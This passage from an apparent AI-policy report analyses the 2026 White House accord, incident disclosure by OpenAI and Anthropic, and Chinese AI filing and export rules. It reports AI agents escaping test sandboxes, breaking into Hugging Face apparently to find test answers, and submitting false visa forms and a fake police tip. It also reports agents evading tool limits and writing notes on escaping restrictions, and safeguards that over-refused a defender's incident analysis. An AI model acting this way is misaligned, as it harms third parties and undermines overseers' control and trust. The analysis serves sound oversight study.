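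State and European rules partly fill this gap in disclosure. California requires developers to describe the involvement of outside evaluators, which could include government testers. Under the EU's code, the AI Office may learn more about what US officials asked OpenAI to change than American customers do.

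## The White House accord and the demand to report incidents

Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report incidents. Serious incidents occurred in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing them. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page safety pledge called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed more incidents, officials declared that every AI company had to report such events promptly.

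### Four layers of control

The six companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, although both develop their own models and sell access to other companies' frontier models.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as Washington's formal acceptance of self-regulation. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces the wording. The accord set no dates for these measures, but officials and the companies agreed on some dates on 3 December. Stan (2026) listed those dates from a White House statement in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

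| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
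| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines are easier to meet than they look. The companies set no date for finishing an audit, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and wait a year for the first findings. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the government will not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to write standards together. In Illinois, developers will also choose their own auditors, but they will have to publish a summary of each audit.

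The accord contains no penalties, but a company that broke its promises could still face legal action. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead their customers, and California can fine a large developer that breaks a promise in its safety framework. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

None of the four layers involves telling anyone outside the company, except the auditor, about an incident. If a model broke into a hospital's network during a test, its developer could fix the fault, inform its directors and keep all of these promises without contacting the hospital.

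### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The White House had tried voluntary promises before, also without penalties. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. Nine more, including Nvidia, had joined by the following summer. All of them promised to let outsiders test their models, protect unreleased model weights from theft and publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

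*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' compliance based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. The companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

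A company that protected its weights well but never described how would also have scored zero, so the low scores show that outsiders often could not check whether companies kept their word, not that companies broke it. The researchers recommended that companies making public commitments also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet them.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in that anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. It is weaker in that its four layers do not include public reporting, which the 2023 commitments did. A future study could therefore count the auditors but might learn nothing about their findings.

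### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in a test environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. Agents running on the models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered the company's systems. Hugging Face had also informed law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. Safeguards that block too much, like the classifier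 Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June, can therefore slow the investigation of an incident.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. The next day, staff found evidence that the company's own agents might have been involved, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. It told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

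OpenAI told the victim within a day of discovering the breach and the public within two, but it had taken nine days to discover it. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that staff had already seen odd behaviour, including notes in which an agent explained how others could escape OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said that report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them. It conceded in its own report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

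OpenAI's quick announcement is weak evidence of how candid it would be if it could keep an incident secret. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The truth was almost certain to come out, and announcing it first at least let OpenAI give its own account.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

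Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began searching its cybersecurity test records for similar escapes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. An outside company had built the test environments, and both it and Anthropic wrongly believed that the environments had no internet access. The models had been told the same and mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

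Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, contacted the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents secret for some time, so its disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's. But rivals, reporters and officials were asking at the time whether other companies had the same problem, and OpenAI had just shown that a developer could admit to such an incident and stay in business.

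Anthropic might not have searched its records without OpenAI's public announcement. A confidential report to the EU's AI Office or to California's disaster agency would not have reached Anthropic, and the April incidents might have gone undiscovered. In September Anthropic reported a much larger search, of 481 million transcripts, which brought the total to four incidents. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

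On 9 October Anthropic published a third set of findings, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a server, got around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these events much less severe than the earlier ones. It briefed the White House, notified each agency and withheld most of the organisations' names, partly at their request.

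Other people soon supplied two of the names, one of which was the State Department. An unnamed official there said that a Claude model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The department processed none of them. Anthropic detected the incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

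The other was the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming that the writer remembered someone who matched a suspect's description. The page contained no such description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or entering personal data but did not mention submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it.

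Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, after 72 days. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. Reporting the tip, as distinct from detecting it, may have taken nine days. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026) says Anthropic told the police on 7 October, but the site is partisan and no other source confirms that date. Nine days would have met California's deadline for reporting an incident but missed New York's, if either state's law had covered a false tip.

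| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Whom it told first | When the public learned | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | 23–24 July | The victims and the testing partner, 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
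| Claude submits visa forms | May and August | Late September | State Department, 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Claude sends a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, reportedly 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

In all four cases the developer took longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would have shortened only the smaller part of each delay, while better monitoring would have shortened the time before discovery.

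### "Will not be tolerated"

The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to Anthropic's disclosures on the day they became public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In a statement to Axios, its leaders said that notifying victims and repairing the damage were national security obligations. They wanted AI companies to disclose incidents promptly, fix them quickly and cooperate with law enforcement. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the organisations involved and the public, and to make amends to anyone harmed. They warned that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated".

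Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The leaders asked for more openness than the European code does, since reports under the code go only to the regulator. But they left out nearly everything a company would need to comply. They apparently did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, and they named no penalty.

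The demand also had no legal basis. Congress had passed no general law requiring AI developers to report incidents, and officials cannot create a binding duty by making a statement to a news outlet. To impose one, an agency normally needs authority from Congress and has to ask for public comment first. Other laws might apply to particular incidents. Breaking into a computer is a federal crime, for example, but prosecutors generally have to prove that someone meant to do it, which is hard when the developer did not know what its model was doing.

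Developers nevertheless had reason to take the demand seriously. Four months earlier the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market with a single letter, and the Pentagon was still keeping Claude out of its contractors' military work. Officials had not named a power they intended to use, but a company reading "will not be tolerated" could easily imagine what they might do. On the licensing scale, the demand was an informal request, though it was phrased as a legal duty.

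The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. They assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

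No reporting standard appears to have followed by early December. The deadlines agreed on 3 December cover internal controls, auditors and boards, but not incident reporting. Developers therefore faced a strongly worded demand to report incidents promptly, with no public definition of what to report or how soon.

It is too early to tell whether the demand has produced more reports. The disclosures in the table all came before the demand or on the same day, so it cannot have caused them. Anthropic briefed the White House before publishing, and that conversation may have influenced what it wrote, but the company had been disclosing incidents since July without such a demand.

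### Changes in testing

The incidents changed how developers test their models, and most of the changes came before officials demanded anything.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the intrusion, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the main model responsible. It also imposed stricter controls on its research systems, accepting that they would slow its work, and delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, agreed to examine the models' behaviour independently.

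Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. It later paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it suspended live internet access for every internal evaluation. The false police tip had come from an ordinary exercise in filling out web pages, so a ban limited to cybersecurity evaluations would not have covered it.

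Cutting off the internet makes testing safer but less realistic. A customer's agent will work on real websites, and a model that behaves well on an imitation website may behave differently on a live one. Imitations can also fail. In one of the October cases, a model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had not loaded or the model had closed it by accident. Anthropic had called in July for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

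Government testers face the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and had received a version without the usual safeguards against hacking.

The European code encourages this kind of testing, which carries some risk of an incident however carefully a developer runs it. If officials punished every incident during testing, a developer could protect itself by testing less, and might then discover the same behaviour only after customers had the model.

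### Punishing delay, punishing incidents and protecting reporters

The task force threatened companies that report late or fix problems badly, but promised nothing to companies that report promptly. The gains and losses from disclosure suggest that it should have rewarded prompt reporting instead, at least for incidents that a developer can expect to keep hidden.

The table below adds various penalties to the earlier example, in which the developer had a 0.3 chance of losing permission if it disclosed an incident, and outsiders had a 0.2 chance of discovering one that it hid. The amounts are again invented.

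| Rule | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new penalty | $60 million | $24.2 million | Hides |
| $10 million for reporting late, counted from the day the developer discovers the incident | $60 million if it reports on time | $26.2 million | Hides |
| $10 million for reporting late, counted from the day of the incident, which the developer discovers months afterwards | $70 million | $26.2 million | Hides |
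| $50 million for the incident itself, however it comes to light | $110 million | $34.2 million | Hides |
| $50 million for the incident itself, but prompt reporters pay nothing and their chance of losing permission falls to 0.1 | $20 million | $34.2 million | Discloses |

A penalty for late reporting does little in this example, because a developer that hides an incident is penalised only if somebody finds out. The penalty can even do harm if the deadline is counted from the day of the incident. A developer that discovers a false police tip after 72 days is already late, so reporting it would guarantee a penalty, while staying silent would carry only a one-in-five chance of one. The Philadelphia police, as a victim, understandably criticised slow detection and slow reporting as a single delay, but an official who set penalties that way would discourage developers from reporting old incidents.

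Punishing the incident itself has the same drawback on a larger scale. The $50 million penalty raises the cost of disclosing by the full amount but the expected cost of hiding by only $10 million. The penalty may still be worthwhile because it gives developers a reason to prevent incidents, an effect the inequality leaves out.

The last row combines that penalty with protection for developers that report promptly. The penalty then encourages disclosure, because a developer can avoid it by reporting an incident and risks it by hiding one. Protection therefore works better when officials are willing to punish companies that conceal incidents. It should not cover recklessness, or a developer could run dangerous tests and escape the consequences by reporting what happened.

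Protection may matter less for incidents with an outside victim who keeps good records. If Hugging Face was almost certain to trace the attack, d was close to 1, and the developer in the example would disclose under every rule in the table. Even with the $50 million penalty and no protection, hiding the incident would cost it $171 million and disclosing it $110 million. Protection could make a difference for incidents that leave no trace outside the company, such as a model deceiving its developer during an internal test.

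Anthropic's July disclosure does not fit the first row well, because the victims had noticed nothing. The company may have thought officials were unlikely to punish it for admitting what OpenAI had just admitted, which would mean a low q. It may also have expected an employee or an outside researcher to reveal the incidents eventually, or thought it owed the victims the truth. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these explanations apply.

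### Evidence from aviation

American pilots face a similar choice, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend the certificate they need to fly. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

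The FAA began a reporting programme in 1975. A year later it asked NASA to receive the reports, because it expected pilots to report more freely to a neutral body with no power to punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

Under the FAA's policy, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rule. The policy does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not protect pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

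NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and more recently has received over 8,000 a month. Protection probably accounts for some of the increase, but there are also more flights than in the 1970s, filing online is easier than posting a form, and airlines' own safety programmes now forward many reports.

Denmark provides a clearer comparison. Until 2001 its air traffic controllers could be punished for mistakes they reported, and they filed about 15 reports a year. Parliament then made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who filed them. Controllers filed more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation safety group called the Global Aviation Information Network. The law also allowed punishment for failing to report, so protection can't explain the whole increase. Like the last row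 of the table, the law made it safer to report a mistake and also riskier to stay silent. Many of the extra reports presumably described minor events, but such events often reveal a problem before anybody gets hurt.

The system would be harder to copy for AI developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but removing a developer's name from a report about a frontier model would not protect the company, because officials would have only a handful of companies to choose from. A developer would therefore need a firm promise that officials would not use the report against it.

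Unlike a pilot reporting a personal mistake, a company also has to decide collectively whether to disclose a problem, and the staff who notice it may not be the ones who decide. Basu recounted that on the day Trump signed the accord, *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Protecting the company would not help an employee whose managers did not want to hear a warning. That employee would need a separate reporting channel and protection from the employer.

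A rule modelled on the FAA's would probably protect a developer that reported a false police tip within 10 days of discovering it. It might not protect a developer whose agents had broken into another company, if officials treated the intrusion as equivalent to an accident or a crime. Lawmakers could extend the protection to such cases, but victims would have good reason to object if it also shielded developers from paying for the damage.

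Choosing who receives the reports may be the hardest part. The FAA gave the job to NASA because pilots would not readily confide in the agency that could ground them. The task force gave it to Michael, whose memo had made the case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In that memo, he had counted Anthropic's public criticism against the company. Anthropic might reasonably worry about what else he would do with a detailed account of its failures.

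## China's registration of AI services and its draft export rules

To get permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must show that the model avoids prohibited content. A national standard sets the number of test questions and the share of answers that may go wrong. These requirements are much more specific than those American officials made in October 2026, when they demanded prompt reports of AI incidents without defining an incident. In the same month, the Chinese government proposed separate licences for exporting advanced AI technology.

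### Who has to file

Seven government departments issued China's interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that, for example, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads false and harmful information. Providers are responsible for the output as its producers, so a company could hardly argue in its defense that a user had asked for it.

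A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" also needs a security assessment and an official filing. The measures don't define that phrase, but a chatbot that discusses current affairs with millions of people fits it. Companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. A Chinese developer can therefore use its strongest model internally for months without filing anything under these measures, whereas California requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

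The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes two procedures. A company with its own model goes through *filing*, while a company whose app calls a model that someone else has already filed goes through *registration*, a lighter process with no security assessment report. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed a national filing and 435 apps or functions had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of each total came in 2025.

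A "filing" is a licence in the ordinary sense, unlike registration in Illinois, because officials can refuse it. The company tests its model and sends the results to the provincial internet regulator, which checks the documents and runs its own tests. If the model fails, the company adjusts it in line with the regulator's comments and resubmits it. The national regulator then repeats the review and issues a filing number if it is satisfied.

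Regulators can order a company that breaks the measures to suspend its service, and can have foreign services blocked. App stores do some of the enforcement. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps two weeks before the measures took effect, telling the developers that they lacked a licence under earlier rules. Stores must now check a service's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The regulator may also take down services that have not filed, especially if they are popular or generate illegal content. The founder of the chatbot Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the AI generated.

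### What officials see

The file describes the algorithm, the training data and the content moderation system. It also includes the keywords the service blocks, the questions the company used in its assessment, and test accounts with and without the moderation rules. The accounts without the rules let officials see the model's unfiltered output. The European code favours giving evaluators a version with few safeguards for a similar reason.

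Very little of this reaches the public. Officials publish a list of filed services and must not disclose any trade secrets they learn. The national standard requires providers to tell users about a service's limitations and summarise the models and algorithms behind it, which is far less than a good system card contains.

The duty to report problems mainly covers content and users. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. It must also report users who use the service illegally, which would include a customer who planned a cyberattack with a chatbot's help. The measures don't mention a model that attacks another company's computers during a test, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

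### Passing the safety assessment

The current standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives it in English. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax were among the companies that helped to draft it. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography
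- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy
- two risks for sensitive services such as medical advice, namely grossly inaccurate content and content that is no help to the user

The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so the company decides what the other 870 are about.

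It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a model cannot pass by refusing to discuss China.

The assessors draw random samples from these banks. The table applies the standard's smallest samples and its pass marks to an invented model.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | The model's result | Outcome |
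|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 930 | Pass |
| Answers free of all 31 risks, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 900 (90%) | 945 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 291 | Pass |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 (5%) | 18 | Fail |

The model must pass every test in the assessment of its output, and it fails because it refused three harmless questions too many. Its developer would have to make it refuse fewer harmless questions while keeping at least 285 of the proper refusals. An American radio station in 1971 could protect itself by dropping an artist altogether, but a Chinese developer that is equally cautious may fail the last test because its model refuses too many harmless questions.

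The pass marks apply to each sample as a whole, so a model could pass on paper even if it gave a bad answer to every question about subversion. If its developer wrote only the minimum of 50 such questions out of 2,000, about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that behaved perfectly otherwise would score 97.5 percent. The refusal bank could contain as few as 20 questions on subversion out of 500, or about 12 in a sample of 300. The model could answer all of them and still refuse 96 percent of the sample. But officials also run their own tests, and they seem very unlikely to approve such a model.

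The standard also requires a company to reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent of them must be clean.

It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. The standard presents its test methods as a reference, and CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

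### Prohibited content and severe risks

None of the 31 risks explicitly covers cyberattacks or biological weapons. A developer could classify a question about making a pathogen under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require any such question. The standard includes instructions to check a model for backdoors and monitor for attacks on it. Those steps protect the model from hackers but do not measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

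China's final standard for generative AI services puts most weight on political content, though its list of risks also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, which would worry a Western company too. Developers need at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the group on socialist values, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination and no set number for the rest. CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* criticised a 2024 draft for mainly targeting content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, but that criticism would be too harsh for the final list.

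To follow the standard, a company must write at least 3,000 test questions and collect 10,000 keywords, all about content, but it has no minimum to meet for hacking or biological misuse. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of a Shanghai conference, found that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance obligation and that regulators concentrate on content rather than catastrophic misuse. This is consistent with laboratories responding to a formal requirement. The laboratories also said that American limits on their computing power reduce the testing they can do. They have an interest in saying so, but a long hacking test with AI agents does need far more computing power than a few hundred questions.

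Independent comparisons suggest that some developers, both in China and elsewhere, do badly on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI in the United States, and Mistral in France, which came last. These companies work under very different laws, so China's emphasis on content cannot fully explain DeepSeek's grade.

Much of the public evidence about dangerous abilities in Chinese models comes from outsiders. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and judged that it "probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model" when it came out. Its developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), is one of the companies on METR's list without the safety framework they promised in Seoul.

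Chinese institutions also test for severe risks, though they say less about individual companies. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks, but CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported. Customers therefore can't tell which model had which problem. A state-affiliated think tank also found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

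Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China, began its own monitoring of frontier AI risks in 2025. The monitoring covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control at 15 developers worldwide. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* explains that developers' own assessments follow no common format and that no independent party verifies them.

Chinese institutions have paid more attention to these risks since 2025:

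- In September 2025 an influential standards body published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to its continuing concern with content, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Version 3.0 followed a year later.
- In February 2026 CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks. The committee behind the filing standard also set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.
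- Seventeen Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, according to China Daily.

These measures have not yet produced a test for severe risks comparable to the one for content. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the AI clause added to China's Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements.

Some developers have taken safety measures that the filing standard does not require. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September and, in October, new limits on using Moonshot AI's Kimi for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. The companies may instead have been responding to customers, foreign criticism or their own tests.

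### The draft export list

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reports that the banned group includes AI systems with high success rates at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves, and models trained on the most sensitive class of state-protected data.

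The licence requirement would cover the core technology of advanced models, including their weights, source code, architecture and methods for training them or running them faster. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would count as advanced if it met any one of three tests:

- **Computing power.** Its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. No released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
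- **Size.** It has at least two trillion parameters, the learned numbers inside a model. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Many Chinese developers build large models that use only a small part of their network at a time, so a threshold based on computing power alone would miss them.
- **Ranking.** It is in the world's top ten for overall performance, use, safety, training efficiency or some other measure. The draft doesn't name the rankings that count.

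Under the draft export rules, how a company shares a restricted model would matter as much as what the model can do. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's answers explaining the differences between sharing methods.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
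| Offers a lightweight version that runs on users' own devices | No licence |
| Releases the technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

This is almost the reverse of the American order on Fable 5, which restricted access.

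Until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement began immediately, although the ministries took comments until 15 November, and it covers exports already under way. Companies have to register when they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports that they must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks officials want the data before they decide what to license.

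### The ministry's reasons and the objections

The ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. It wanted to keep AI under human control and to stop criminals or other hostile groups from using Chinese technology to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. It promised that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and said it had consulted the main companies in advance.

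The ban on malicious-code technology fits these reasons well, but other items, such as the licence requirement for software that translates languages spoken in China, fit less easily. ChinaTalk reads the controls on frontier models and chip designs mainly as protection for intellectual property. Xi Jinping has argued that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security, so the government may see no conflict between the two aims. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant, who called the proposal "more than routine maintenance" and pointed out that it targets industries where China has a growing advantage.

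Critics worry most about official discretion. Colville expects open-source releases to continue much as before, because they are part of the government's AI strategy and officials seem more interested in monitoring them than in obstructing them. But he argues that the ministries have given themselves a way to delay or block the best releases later. China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology exports. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, but after China announced controls on rare earths in 2025, slow processing of ordinary licences severely disrupted international supply.

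Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, warned that Indian businesses that run Chinese models on their own computers could face uncertainty over future releases. Chinese developers increasingly depend on foreign revenue, according to the Asia Society, though much of it comes from selling access to their models, which the draft rules would not restrict.

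### The exemption and early publication

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper. This gives developers a reason to publish before the list is final, and ChinaTalk saw an incentive to quickly release any model that would exceed the thresholds.

The strength of that incentive depends on whether companies trust the automatic licence. A developer with a three-trillion-parameter model could release it early and never need a licence for those weights, or wait and apply for one. If the licence is immediate, the developer loses almost nothing by waiting. But if officials might ask questions, it has a good reason to release the model now, perhaps before it has finished testing, and it could not undo a mistake afterwards.

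DeepSeek released DeepInfer, a system for running AI models more efficiently, four days after the announcement. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because it speeds up a model that topped one popular usage ranking. The timing alone doesn't show that DeepSeek was rushing, because four days is a short time to prepare such a release and the Asia Society had already reported that the company meant to keep publishing its weights.

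On 22 October, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without difficulty and had then released technology as open source and licensed it abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The government had good reason to publicise an easy success, but two leading developers did complete registration within a week, which supports Concordia AI's view that the controls are "not the end of open weight".

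The exemption encourages developers to publish weights and methods, but it gives them no reason to publish safety tests, and other parts of the draft may discourage them from doing so. A developer that reported a high success rate at escaping from test environments would be giving evidence that its model belongs on the banned list. Good results could also discourage publication, because a model ranked in the world's top ten for safety would come under the licence requirement.

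## How control through licences differs from rules on content

China's filing system is both a licence and a content rule, since a company gets permission to offer a chatbot by showing what the chatbot will and won't write. Most other cases are easier to classify. The US export order on Claude Fable 5 controlled who could use the model and set no rule about its answers. California's SB 53 is a content rule in the strict sense, because it dictates what a developer's documents must contain but doesn't require permission to release a model. Content rules can therefore increase what the public knows as well as limit it.

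### Five points of comparison

An official enforcing a content rule decides whether the company may, or must, publish the sentence from the earlier example, "our new model broke into a hospital network during a test". Under a licensing system, the official instead decides whether the company may sell or export the model, even if the official's actual objection is to the sentence.

Legislators normally publish content rules because people can obey them only if they know about them. An official with power over a company's licence can make a demand privately, by telephone. If the company drops a statement after such a call, it has no written order to challenge in court, whereas it could have appealed a fine for publishing the statement.

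How much companies censor themselves depends more on how precise a requirement is than on whether it is a content rule or a licence condition. A company that knows exactly which words are illegal can publish everything else. It has to guess what is acceptable if the content rule is vague, or if it fears losing its permit for annoying an official. Under a licence with published pass marks, like China's, a model can even be penalised for refusing too much.

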